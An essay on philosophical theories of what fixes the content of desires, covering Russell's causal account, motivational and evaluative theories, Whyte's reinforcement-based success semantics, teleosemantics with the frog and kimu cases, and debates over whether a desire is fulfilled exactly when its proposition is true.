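The notion of "optimal conditions" raises another difficulty. In dim light, a wax apple may cause the same belief in Karl as a real one. To say that the belief is about real apples, we need a reason to count dim light as not optimal. That reason can't just be that Karl makes mistakes in dim light, because calling them mistakes already assumes what his belief is about. Stanley cites the philosopher Barry Loewer's requirement that a theory of this kind specify the conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. Stalnaker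 needs a way to do this, just as Russell needed a way to recognise an accident without already knowing what the agent wanted.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to start with desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs, as the philosopher J. T. Whyte tried to do by appealing to reinforcement. In Karl's case, it seems more natural to start with perception, because we know what he was looking at.

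Even if perception settles whether a desire is for apples or pears, it may leave other such questions open. Stanley explains that, for Stalnaker, two contents are the same if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, so on this view a desire to meet one has the same content as a desire to meet the other. Yet a reader who didn't know this might have travelled miles to meet Twain and crossed the street to avoid Clemens. Stalnaker held that sentences with the same content can be used to make different assertions, but Stanley doubts that this deals with all such cases.

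### Pineda-Oliva's case for the theory

Pineda-Oliva is mainly defending a view about what kind of state a desire is, so none of this refutes him. His definition mentions the thing desired and the accuracy of the person's beliefs, so it assumes that desires and beliefs already have contents. His main argument is that rival theories can't explain why desires usually end when people believe they have got what they wanted.

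On the evaluative theory, wanting to speak to your boss about a pay rise consists in that action appearing good to you. But it may appear just as good after you have done it. Pineda-Oliva raises the same objection to the deontic theory, on which a desire presents something as what ought to be. Federico Lauria, who defends that theory, replies that norms disappear once people meet them. If Sam ought to answer a question, his obligation ends when he answers. Pineda-Oliva points out that a rule against smoking in class still applies when nobody is smoking.

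The motivational theory more easily explains why the desire ends. Once you believe you have spoken to your boss, you are no longer disposed to make that happen. Some evaluative theorists say that a desire need not represent its object as good but represents it in a special way, or "mode". Pineda-Oliva thinks that if this mode consists in what the desire causes, it will have to include moving the person to act, and the theory will become the same as his own.

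This is a good argument against theories that leave out motivation. It is less effective against the view that a desire is partly an evaluation and partly a disposition to act. A defender of that view could say that the desire ends because the disposition is lost, but that the disposition alone was never enough for a desire.

### The nervous tennis player

Dennis Stampe objected that beliefs can dispose people to do things they don't want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a tennis player who believes that if he serves in a certain way, he will double fault (miss both serves and lose the point). The thought makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way. So he is disposed to do something that would bring about a double fault if his belief were true, even though he doesn't want to double fault.

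Smith's wording suggests a reply. Someone who wanted to double fault would be disposed to use any method he believed would work, and the easiest would be to hit both balls into the net. The nervous player has no such disposition, because his fear produces only one particular movement.

The reply would fail if fear could make someone do anything he believed would lead to the result he dreaded. Human fear may not be able to do this, but a definition of desire should still make clear why such fear wouldn't count as desire. Some theorists therefore define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, and point out that causing double faults is not the function of a belief about them. They then have to explain what gives a state its function.

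Other philosophers think that a belief can move people in the ordinary way, without any nervousness. A parent may go to a school meeting just because she judges that it would be good to go. A motivational theorist can say that she must also want to go. But lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, it is trivial that every action involves one. To avoid this, the theorist needs some independent reason to think that the parent's judgment couldn't have moved her by itself.

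### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it in order to hear anything. In Lauria and Deonna's version, the person sees nothing good in turning on radios. Quinn thought that such a person does not want to turn them on, and evaluative theorists such as Graham Oddie agree. If they are right, being disposed to bring something about is not enough for wanting it.

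Pineda-Oliva replies that the case seems odd because the man has no further purpose, but people sometimes act without one. Someone may follow a bird's flight with his eyes just because he wants to, and we accept this as an explanation. Pineda-Oliva then changes the example so that an evil demon gives someone a disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, this person turns on the radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise and starts to sing. Pineda-Oliva thinks we would readily say that he wants noise.

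Oddie might object that the man with the radios could sincerely say that he detests turning them on. Pineda-Oliva compares him to a drug addict who says she detests drugs while taking them. She wants the drug, but she also wants not to want it.

The noise example is persuasive partly because it differs from Quinn's. The man who wants noise looks for different ways to make it. Quinn's man may only respond to the sight of a silent radio, and Pineda-Oliva says that such a disposition can be a habit and not a desire. He gives the example of his own habit of pacing when he answers the telephone. The ringing always triggers the same behaviour, whereas his desire to visit Canada can lead him to do many different things in different circumstances. So before deciding whether Quinn's man has a desire, we should ask what else he would do. If he would buy batteries for a dead radio or borrow a key to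 reach one in a locked room, he is more like the man who wants noise. If he would do nothing of the kind, a motivational theorist can agree with Quinn that he has no desire.

Quinn's example is mainly about whether the man's state is a desire, and it gives us no reason to doubt that dispositions can determine what a desire is for. The man's dispositions may even settle whether he is after radios being on or after turning them on himself, which Quinn's description leaves open. If he would happily let a friend turn them on, he is probably after their being on.

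### Wishes that lead to no action

Russell's theory did not cover Baumann's desire to be in Paris within ten minutes, because that desire leads to no behaviour. But someone can have a disposition to act without acting on it. Pineda-Oliva discusses someone who wants the temperature to drop and does nothing about it, but who would try to lower it if she came to believe she could. Similarly, Baumann would presumably set off for Paris if he believed somebody had found a way to get him there in time.

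Lauria has an example in which this reply doesn't work. He imagines a Romeo so depressed that he has lost every disposition to act, though he still wants Juliet to fare well and believes he could help her. Lauria says that the depression has damaged whatever produces the disposition, rather than just hiding it. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. It is hard to see why, since people with severe depression sometimes say that they care about things they can't bring themselves to act on. A motivational theorist would do better to reply that such people still have dispositions to act, but that these are very weak or that the illness prevents them from showing.

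Other desires seem unsuited to action altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Bribing the committee wouldn't satisfy the last desire, because the decision would then depend on what one did.

One response is that people can have dispositions even in these cases, although reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Perhaps someone who believed that a ritual could prevent his own birth would be disposed to perform it. But he would have to be very confused to believe this, and what he would do in that state may be poor evidence of what he wants now.

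Another response is that these are wishes, not desires. Smith includes hopes and wishes under the broader term "pro-attitude", which covers any favourable attitude. This may save the theory of what a desire is, but it doesn't explain the content of a wish. Someone who wishes never to have been born wishes for something different from someone who wishes that pi were rational, although neither is doing anything about it. The obvious explanation is that they can understand and think about these propositions, and so can wish that they were true. If that is right, at least some attitudes get their content from a person's capacity for thought, and not from what they dispose the person to do.

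## Reinforcement and biological function as sources of content

When Annie wants chocolate and finds some in the fridge, her desire usually goes away, and she becomes more likely to go to the fridge the next time she wants chocolate. In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), J. T. Whyte used both effects to explain what some desires are desires for. Since belief and desire seem to be defined in terms of each other, he hoped to find a few desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs and build his account from those.

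### Endings that reinforce behaviour

Whyte called these desires "basic". Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs his proposal roughly as follows. A basic desire is for a certain outcome if and only if:

1. The desire causes an action that brings about the outcome, and the outcome makes the desire go away.
2. The ending of the desire makes it more likely that the same desire will cause the same action in future.

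Condition 1 is close to Russell's theory. Condition 2 requires reinforcement, which Russell mentioned only as a reason to deny that an animal wants to fall off a cliff.

The punch in the stomach fails condition 2, because it won't make the man more likely to walk to the same fruit bowl when he next wants an apple. In Chandler's milder example, a glass of sour milk can end someone's desire for food, but it won't encourage her to drink sour milk the next time she is hungry.

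These conditions cover only outcomes that actually occur. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, reads Whyte as saying that a desire is for an outcome that would end it and would reinforce the behaviour that led there, whether or not that outcome occurs. The diner who gave up on spaghetti carbonara had wanted carbonara, because a plateful would have ended his desire and made him more likely to go back to the same restaurant. On this reading, Whyte's theory avoids Wittgenstein's objection about future experience, because it depends only on how the diner would react.

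Reinforcement is harder to use as a guide to what a desire is for when someone has two desires at once. Shojaeenejad imagines a hungry person who watches disgusting videos and loses her appetite. Normally she wouldn't watch them the next time she was hungry, but she might if she also wanted to stop feeling hungry. Shojaeenejad seems right that the videos would then serve that second desire. But her hunger also helped cause her to watch the videos, they ended it, and she is now more likely to watch them when it returns. We have to know something about what she wants before we can say which desire the reinforcement belongs to.

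Wittgenstein's pear also remains a problem, because the man who enjoyed it may well go back to the same bowl next time. Whyte could say that the man's basic desire was just for fruit and that his wish for an apple in particular wasn't basic, but Whyte would then need another account of that wish.

### Hidden cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte himself saw that the two conditions don't always pick out the right outcome. Suppose a woman wants some cherries, and somebody slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. Her desire is fulfilled without cessation or satisfaction. Because she doesn't know she has the cherries, she goes on wanting some, feels no better, and becomes no more likely to repeat whatever led to the gift.

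The opposite happens with imitation cherries. A woman wants to eat genuine cherries, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, but she can't tell them from imitations. If a trader sells her imitations, she will enjoy them, stop wanting cherries and probably go back to his stall. As with Annie's imitation ham, she is satisfied and her desire has ceased, but it has not been fulfilled.

Shojaeenejad describes a similar mistake about money. Someone who wants to be richer sends her savings to a fraudulent investment service. The numbers on her screen go up, so she stops worrying and later sends more. The swindle works because the false numbers reinforce her behaviour just as a real profit would.

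In another of Shojaeenejad's cases, a paralysed man wants cherries. Somebody puts cherries in his mouth and moves his jaws and throat until he has swallowed them. His desire comes true and presumably ends, but he did nothing that the outcome could reinforce. By Baumann's definition, he isn't satisfied either.

### Normal conditions

Whyte tried to exclude such cases by considering only what would happen under normal conditions. He couldn't define these as the conditions under which only fulfilment ends the desire and provides reinforcement, because we would already have to know the desire's content to apply the definition. He also couldn't define them as the usual conditions, because people might usually be mistaken. If most of the cherries on sale were imitations, the woman at the stall could still want genuine ones.

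He settled on the condition that an outcome counts only if it would still have both effects however much the person's perception improved. With a better palate, the woman could tell the imitations from genuine cherries, and the imitations would no longer satisfy her. The other woman would have noticed the cherries in her handbag if she had been more aware of her surroundings.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because to decide what counts as an improvement, "assumptions have to be made about what I want" (quoted in Shojaeenejad). Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious. We could say that a person's perception improves whenever she can tell more things apart, whatever she wants.

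But then we have to count every such improvement, including an ability to tell microscopic events apart. If Annie could see everything living on the skin of a genuine cherry, she might find cherries disgusting, but this wouldn't show that she doesn't want them now. We would like to count only the improvements that help her recognise cherries, but to pick those out we need to know that she wants cherries. Better perception might also change her desire. With a more discriminating palate, she might want only one variety, whereas now any cherry would do.

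Sharper senses don't help with every case. Even if the paralysed man could taste his cherries, there would be no behaviour to reinforce, and the man who enjoyed the pear already knew that it was a pear.

### From basic desires to the rest

Even if reinforcement gave the right content for basic desires, most of what people want would remain unexplained. Some people want an undertaker to cremate them, or want their distant descendants to prosper. These desires come true only after their owners are dead, so their coming true can't reinforce anything. Whyte planned to reach them in three steps:

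1. Reinforcement gives the content of the basic desires.
2. A belief is true in whatever conditions would guarantee the fulfilment of any desire that combines with it to cause an action.
3. Any other desire is for whatever its actions would be guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them were true.

Chandler argues that nobody can get from the first step to the third. For example, Annie's belief that the corner shop sells cherries sends her there when she wants to eat some. If this belief combines with no other desire, working out its content won't tell us what else she wants. If it also combines with a desire to please her grandmother, we can't complete the second step, which mentions every desire the belief combines with. We would already need to know the content of the desire to please her grandmother, which we were hoping to find at the third step.

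This is a serious objection to Whyte's wording, but a defender could change it. We could work out what Annie believes from her basic desires alone, use those beliefs to find the content of some further desires, and then use those desires to make her beliefs more precise. Shojaeenejad proposes doing this in a series of levels. Beliefs at each level get their content from desires at the same level, and more complex desires get theirs from beliefs one level down. Shojaeenejad also drops the word "guarantee", so that a true belief only has to make success more likely.

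The content assigned at the lower levels would be very coarse. If we consider only Annie's desire to eat cherries, her belief that the shop sells them is hard to distinguish from a belief that it gives them away, since with either belief she would go there and get the cherries. Her desire to save money might distinguish the two beliefs, but it belongs to a higher level. So the content we assign at the start has to be provisional, and it isn't obvious that adding more desires would always settle it.

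### Starting with sensations

Shojaeenejad thinks Whyte was wrong to begin with a desire for cherries. That desire isn't independent of belief, because whether cherries end it depends on whether the person believes she has got them. Shojaeenejad would begin with "immediate desires" for one's own experiences, such as a taste or a pleasure. A taste of cherries can end a desire for that taste, and reinforce whatever produced the taste, even if the person has no beliefs about what she is tasting.

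This proposal handles both of Whyte's counterexamples. Imitation cherries have the right taste, so a desire for the taste is fulfilled when they satisfy it. Nobody tastes cherries hidden in a handbag, so they don't fulfil it. The proposal also suits infants and animals, which feel hunger, thirst and itches but may be unable to form beliefs about their own experiences. Adults can misjudge such desires. Someone who thinks she craves genuine cherries may discover that she only wanted the taste, if imitations still please her just as much once she knows what they are.

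Suppose an infant who wants the taste of cherries reaches for a small, round, red object. Some state of the infant combines with the desire to cause the reaching, which will succeed only if the object tastes of cherries. On this theory, the state therefore represents the object as something that will taste of cherries. If the object is a cherry tomato or a painted stone, the state misrepresents it. This matters because a state introduced as a cause of the reaching can now be wrong about the world outside the infant.

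The theory works best for itches and thirst, which stop once people get what they want. Whether it works for the taste of a cherry is less clear, because the taste raises the same difficulty as the salted nut. The paralysed man is also still a problem, because he gets the taste without doing anything. We could reply that the taste would have reinforced his behaviour if he had produced it himself, and this change to the theory seems harmless.

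A larger difficulty is explaining how anyone comes to want real cherries. A machine that gave someone the right tastes and feelings whenever she made the right movements would fulfil her immediate desires as well as an orchard would. To want cherries and not just their taste, she must be able to represent what a thing is, or what caused an experience, apart from how it seems to her. The proposal leaves this ability to the higher levels, so it postpones the problem of the imitation cherries.

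### Learning that has already happened

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske also used learning to explain content, but he appealed to what an animal has actually learned. Shojaeenejad illustrates the difference with a creature called Mickey, who presses a button when he is hungry and a human is present. A recording of human sounds might now make him press it too. But if pressing the button in the presence of humans reinforced the habit, Mickey wants to press it when a human is there, and he is mistaken when he responds to the recording.

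The same idea gives another answer to the problem of the imitation cherries. If Annie learned to look for cherries only from genuine ones, we can say she wants genuine ones, however much she enjoys the imitations. We don't have to ask what she would do with a better palate. But a woman who grew up on imitations would presumably want imitations, even if she sincerely said she wanted the real fruit.

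An appeal to actual learning also leaves some apparent desires without content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide and happen to form an exact copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, has never learned anything, so if he reaches for a glass of water and drinks it, Dretske's theory implies that he didn't want water. Whyte can say that he did, since a drink would have ended his state and reinforced the reaching.

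Dretske replied with an example in which a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a perfect copy of his old car, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the tank. He argues that the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything, although we may want to say that it is. He thinks we are misled in the same way by Swampman's apparent desires. The comparison is less persuasive if Swampman can feel thirsty, because a fuel gauge has no experience of needing anything.

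Some recent writers instead use reinforcement to explain what makes a state a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive learning from rewards. On this view, even a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes that to desire *p* is for the brain's reward system to expect *p* to be rewarding. Both definitions assume a state that already represents *p*, so they need another account of how it came to do so.

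### The effects that selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look much further back than an individual's learning. In 1984 both proposed theories on which content depends on biological function. Philosophers call such theories "teleosemantics", and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes them as the most popular attempt to explain content in natural terms. On the usual view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, which helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it played no part in their selection. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

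For Papineau, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a desire is for "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". If selection favoured a desire because it led people to get food, it is a desire for food. Papineau can then work out what people believe from what they desire and do. If this desire sends someone to the fridge, and going there will get her food only if there is some in it, she believes that there is food in the fridge.

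A theory of this kind separates fulfilment from both cessation and satisfaction. A punch in the stomach can end hunger without fulfilling it, because that isn't what selection favoured hunger for. Eating a sweet-tasting imitation with no food value may end hunger pleasantly, but it doesn't do what selection favoured hunger for either. A desire also doesn't have to succeed most of the time, as long as it succeeded often enough in the past for selection to favour it.

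We don't always want what helped our ancestors to reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may want sex without wanting babies, though babies may be the reason selection favoured the desire. If the desire were for babies, a couple who used contraception would be preventing the fulfilment of their own desire.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski makes the same point with imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. Meanwhile, predators called snorf hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads because it keeps the kimu out of their way. Pietroski says that the kimu want to see red. They may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody planted a red flag among some snorf, the kimu would eagerly run towards it.

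Millikan's theory implies that the state that red produces in the kimu represents an area with fewer snorf. She accepts this, and argues that animals must be able to represent useful properties that they can't see. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious, but we would still say that it takes the plant for food. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. That is true, but the kimu don't climb to avoid predators. What they would do with the flag is strong evidence that they desire red, and that this explains how the desire happened to protect them.

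### Flies, food or dark specks

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually swallows a fly. Does it want flies, food or just small dark moving things? The answer determines when the frog has made a mistake:

| What the frog is after | A fly | A small edible beetle | A lead pellet | An experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | Right | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
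| Food | Right | Right | Mistake | Mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving | Right | Right | Right | Mistake |

Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't decide between such answers. If all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies, then snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Even if two properties always occur together, only one of them may have helped the animal survive. Hearts thump when they pump, for example, but only the pumping helped animals survive.

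This reply doesn't settle what the frog is after, because more than one property of the fly helped the frog. Being small, dark and moving made the fly visible, and being nutritious made it worth catching. Snapping led the frog to swallow something, which nourished it and so helped it survive and breed. Selection favoured the whole sequence, so we need a further reason to choose one part of it as the content.

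Millikan looks at the systems that use the frog's visual state. One of them has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. So on her view the state represents food. Critics object that feeding the frog also depended on other conditions, such as the fly not being infected and no hungry crow standing nearby. They ask why the content doesn't include those conditions too.

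Karen Neander looks at what the frog's eyes and brain evolved to respond to. A frog can't tell whether something is nutritious before swallowing it, so selection can't have favoured its visual system for detecting nutrition. On her view, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. It can still misrepresent, as when a frog with a damaged brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

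Neander's answer is about what the frog sees, so it is compatible with the idea that the frog wants food. Perhaps a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it accurately but not got what it wanted. This seems the most natural description, but if selection favoured hunger because it led to food, it also favoured hunger because food led to survival and offspring. Papineau accepts that content is indeterminate in animals without separate beliefs and desires, so there may be no fact about whether the frog wants food, survival or offspring. That is easy to accept for frogs but much harder to accept for a person who has just said that she wants lunch.

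### Desires without a history

People can also want things that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns and two half cabbages as breasts. If somebody forms this desire in order to prove Papineau wrong, it has no history of selection, so a theory that applies to each desire as a whole gives it no content. Other desires, such as a desire for rain tomorrow, can't bring about what is desired. Still others, such as a desire to smoke, bring it about but harm the person by doing so, and selection would hardly favour them for that effect.

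Millikan replies with the example of an octopus. Selection favoured the mechanism that colours its skin because the mechanism matched the octopus to its surroundings. If the octopus settles on a sea floor unlike any its ancestors encountered, its new skin pattern still has the function of matching that floor, because matching the surroundings is what the mechanism is for. Similarly, a new mental state can get a function from the mechanism that produced it. But the sea floor is already there for the pattern to match, while nothing in the world corresponds in advance to a new desire. The mechanism that forms desires may have the general function of helping us to survive, and a dance in cabbages doesn't obviously do that.

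A better reply is that the dancer already has the concepts of a magnolia, a carrot and dancing. If each of these got its content from learning or evolution, she can combine them into a new desire. Papineau can accept this, but then has to explain why a strange desire gets its content from its parts while the desire for food gets it from its own history.

A causal theory that takes this route can meet Wittgenstein's objection about the pear. Suppose causes in the man's past connected his concept of an apple with apples. His wish is then for an apple because he formed it using that concept, even if a pear ends the wish and pleases him more. Those causes fixed the content, and the ending of the wish had no part in it. The wish's power to move him is not enough to fix the content, since the same concept could occur in a belief or an idle thought. The theory would still have to explain how people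 get from simple concepts to ones such as democracy or tomorrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most serious objection to theories based on biological function.

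## What propositional content adds to motivation

Suppose the man at the fruit bowl formed his wish using a concept of apples, however he acquired it. His wish then has a propositional content, that he eats an apple, as well as the power to make him walk across the room. Russell hoped to explain the wish by that power alone. Wittgenstein objected that nothing would then settle what counts as success for a man who never gets his apple. It would also be hard to understand how the man works out where to go.

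### Reasoning from a desire

Baumann gives the example of someone who wants to get into the city centre quickly and believes that the best way to do so is to take a train. If he is rational, he should then want to take a train. His reasoning makes sense because he wants what he believes the train will bring about. If the desire had no content in common with the belief, the belief would not help him decide what to do.

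Baumann finds it hard to see how Russell's theory could allow for reasoning of this kind. This may be a little unfair, since Russell allowed that people learn what ends their discomforts, and someone who believes that food will end hers has some reason to look for food. But the same reasoning would also support ending the discomfort without getting what one wants. Suppose Annie misses her sister and wants to see her, and somebody offers her a pill that would erase the desire. If she were only looking for something to end her discomfort, the pill would do as well as a train ticket, and it might be cheaper. Annie would normally say that the pill would not get her what she wants. She might take it if the longing became unbearable, but she would then be acting on a different desire, the desire to stop longing.

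### The argument from sensitivity to description

Baumann uses cases like that of Stephane, who wants some of the cake on the left but doesn't know that it is yesterday's last cake, against theories that identify what a desire is for with what ends it. Here is the argument in full, with another of his examples:

1. Annie wants a ham sandwich from the shop next door.
2. Ham sandwiches are the cheapest sandwiches that the shop sells.
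3. It doesn't follow that Annie wants one of the cheapest sandwiches that the shop sells.
4. If eating a ham sandwich from the shop ended her restlessness, then eating one of its cheapest sandwiches ended her restlessness, because this was the same event.
5. So to say what Annie wants is not just to say which event ends her restlessness.

Philosophers call reports like the one in step 1 "referentially opaque", which means that replacing one correct description with another can make them false.

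Some reports of desire stay true after the replacement. If we point at the cake on the left and say that Stephane wants some of it, our report remains true when we call it yesterday's last cake. Philosophers call this a *de re* report, one about a thing, and contrast it with a *de dicto* report, which gives the content as the person would think of it. Baumann sets *de re* reports aside because they leave out what the person is after. We can know that there was some hemlock Chuck wanted to drink without knowing whether he wanted to die or was just thirsty.

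A defender of Russell could answer that only some of the sandwich's properties explain why it ended Annie's restlessness. It did so because it was filling, not because it was cheap. This answer would rule out a desire for a cheap sandwich, but it would also rule out a desire for a ham sandwich, since a cheese one would have been just as filling.

A theory based on dispositions does better, because what people are disposed to do also depends on how they think of things. Annie would still buy ham if it were the most expensive filling, and Stephane might not get up if he heard only that some of yesterday's last cake was left. But using this dependence requires specifying what they believe about the cake or the sandwich, so the theory needs an account of the content of beliefs.

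### How far the objection to Russell goes

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- What ends a desire doesn't determine its content.
- No facts about causes and effects determine its content.

Wittgenstein's example of the punch in the stomach shows only that a man can want an apple even when something else ends his desire. It doesn't show that his wanting an apple is independent of all other causal facts about him. He may have learned the word "apple" from people who were holding apples, and he would have taken an apple if somebody had offered him one. To show that such facts also fail to determine what he wants, we would need two people who were alike in all of them and still wanted different things, but the example describes only one man.

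The internal relation between a wish and its fulfilment doesn't support the wider claim either. A wish may be for an apple because of its causes, just as a portrait is of Churchill partly because he sat for it. If the wish is for an apple, it follows that only an apple fulfils it. So this objection doesn't refute the causal theories that appeal to past learning or biological function, whatever their other difficulties.

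### Is a desire that *p* fulfilled exactly when *p* is true?

The standard view, as Shaw calls it, is that a desire is fulfilled if its content is true and unfulfilled otherwise. But some desires don't seem to fit this view.

Suppose Fiona says that she wants to catch a fish, and she catches a minnow too small to eat. Her report of her desire seems to be true, and the proposition it mentions, that she catches a fish, is true too, yet her desire is unfulfilled. As Farokhi Kakesh explains, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara called this the problem of underspecification.

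The philosopher David Braun defends the standard view in two ways. He suggests Fiona may be saying something strictly false to convey something true, as people do when they exaggerate. He also suggests she may have two desires, one for a fish and one for a fish big enough to eat. The minnow would then fulfil her desire for a fish, though she would still be dissatisfied.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue against both suggestions. In their example, Millie is eating a biscuit and says she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator has gone off. They compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take back her claim if somebody corrects her, but Millie has nothing to take back if somebody tells her that she really wants fresh milk, because she wants milk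 and she wants fresh milk.

Grant and Phillips-Brown argue against the idea of two desires by appealing to what people are disposed to do. If Millie had a desire that any milk would fulfil, she should feel some pull towards the spoiled milk, and she feels none. One could reply that the pull is there but her desire not to be sick overcomes it, much as the fear of bankruptcy may stop someone from buying a Porsche. So they add the case of Trina, who wants a tree planted by tonight to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She believes that the only trees she can get today are bonsais. If you offered to plant a bonsai for her, at no trouble to her, she would be indifferent. No other desire is holding her back, so it seems she never had a desire that any tree would fulfil.

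Grant and Phillips-Brown argue convincingly that someone can want *p* without having a desire that is fulfilled whenever *p* is true. But their argument counts more against a view about reports of desires than against a view about desires themselves. They also say that Millie may have a desire that is fulfilled exactly when she drinks fresh milk. If so, there is still a proposition whose truth would fulfil her desire, and "I want to drink milk" gives only part of it. The standard view therefore fails if *p* is whatever the speaker mentioned, but not if *p* is the full content of the desire.

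Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view with the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto*. In the example, Jamie says that he wants a Persian rug, and his mother gives him one that hangs on the wall, when he wanted one for his living room. Farokhi Kakesh argues that his mother was wrong to take his words to mean any Persian rug. That is true, but Jamie needn't have a particular rug in mind either, and Farokhi Kakesh allows that Jamie may want only a certain type. This is much the same as saying that the content of Jamie's desire is more specific than his report of it.

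Millie probably never thought about spoiled milk when she formed her desire, but her reason for wanting milk may help exclude it from the content. Similarly, Trina wants a tree to hide the statue, and a bonsai wouldn't hide it. Where there is no further purpose, what the person would accept or refuse may determine the content. In that case, motivation helps to determine the content, though what ends the desire does not.

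The same examples are a problem for the motivational account. Grant and Phillips-Brown list Stalnaker among philosophers who hold that anyone who wants *p* is disposed to do what she believes will bring *p* about. But Millie wants to drink milk and isn't disposed to drink the only milk she thinks she can get. The account needs to specify the full content of her desire exactly. Drinking fresh milk would make it true that Millie drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle, but she isn't disposed to sprain her ankle.

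### Desires that lapse

Derek Parfit discussed a wish to swim later, when the moon rises. Suppose the person with this wish, whom Farokhi Kakesh calls Derek, wants to swim only if he still feels like it at the time. When the moon rises, he no longer feels like it, so he stays at home. On the standard view, his earlier desire is unfulfilled, which seems odd, since he had exactly the evening he wanted.

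Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold that a desire relates a person to two propositions (*Desires with Presuppositions*, 2008). One states what the person wants, and the other states a condition on which the desire applies. If that condition does not hold, then according to them the desire is cancelled and is neither fulfilled nor unfulfilled, rather like a bet on a match that never takes place. In most desires, the condition is trivial and always holds.

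It may seem simpler to keep one proposition and put the condition inside it, so that Derek wants that he swims if he still wants to. But logicians usually count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Derek's desire would then come true as soon as he lost it. The three proposals give different results:

| At moonrise | He wants that he swims | He wants that he swims if he still wants to | Two propositions |
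|---|---|---|---|
| He still wants to swim, and swims | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| He still wants to swim, but doesn't | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| He no longer wants to, but swims with friends | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Cancelled |
| He no longer wants to, and doesn't | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Cancelled |

Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh think the standard view gives acceptable answers here and that we resist them because "satisfied" has several meanings. Shaw says that when we refuse to call a lost desire satisfied, we may mean that it can no longer end in the normal way, just as a song that has ended can't end again. Farokhi Kakesh says we feel nothing about a desire we have lost and so assume it can't have come true or failed to come true. But if Jane wanted as a girl to become an actress and never did, her childhood desire didn't come true. She may not mind, and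 the old desire gives her no reason to start auditioning.

These explanations make the standard view's answers about Derek easier to accept. McDaniel and Bradley's proposal also has a complication, which Shaw says they recognise: the condition on Derek's desire mentions a desire that is itself conditional, so they need a more elaborate account. Their idea of a cancelled desire has more appeal in another example from *Desires with Presuppositions*, a child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas. The child may still have this desire, so the difficulty isn't that it has lapsed. The standard view can count the desire as unfulfilled because there is no Santa, but calling it unfulfilled suggests that Santa had a bad Christmas.

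None of this supports Russell's view, because nobody in the dispute thinks that Derek wanted to lose interest in swimming, though that ended his desire. They disagree about which proposition, or pair of propositions, he had in mind before the moon rose.

### Desires for things

Other philosophers reject the standard view's starting assumption that every desire has a proposition as its content. Paul Thagard points out that people say they want a beer or an ice cream, and that neither is a state of affairs. Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, replies that naming the thing doesn't say enough about the desire. Suppose Jenny and Charles both want a certain film star, but Jenny wants to make love to him and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the film star were the content of their desires, they would want the same thing. We also couldn't explain why someone who wants chocolate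 and a diamond necklace eats the chocolate and wears the necklace.

Thagard's side could say that Jenny and Charles have different kinds of attitude towards the same person: Jenny has a desire-to-make-love-to and Charles has a desire-to-eat. Sinhababu objects that this would require a separate kind of attitude for everything people might want to do with anything. It would be hard to explain why all these attitudes move people to act and make them pleased when they succeed. It is simpler to say that they are all desires with different contents.

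Alex Grzankowski's examples are mostly about liking and fearing. He imagines Adam and Barry, who have led identical lives and never met a snake. Adam inherited an evolved fear of snakes, but Barry did not. Grzankowski thinks they share all their propositional attitudes, so Adam's fear must be directed at snakes rather than at a proposition. Sinhababu replies that Adam would grow more frightened if a snake came nearer, but not if it coiled into the shape of a *d*. This suggests that he is afraid of being near snakes.

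Sinhababu shows that the content of a desire has to include some relation to the thing desired. It is less clear that the content has to be a complete proposition. "To eat chocolate" includes a relation but leaves out who is to eat it, and Lewis thought that the contents of attitudes were properties that people ascribe to themselves. Sinhababu accepts this as a version of the propositional view, because such contents specify what would have to happen for the desire to be fulfilled. If someone wanted chocolate, but not to eat it or even for it to exist or anything else in particular, it is hard to see what would count as getting it.

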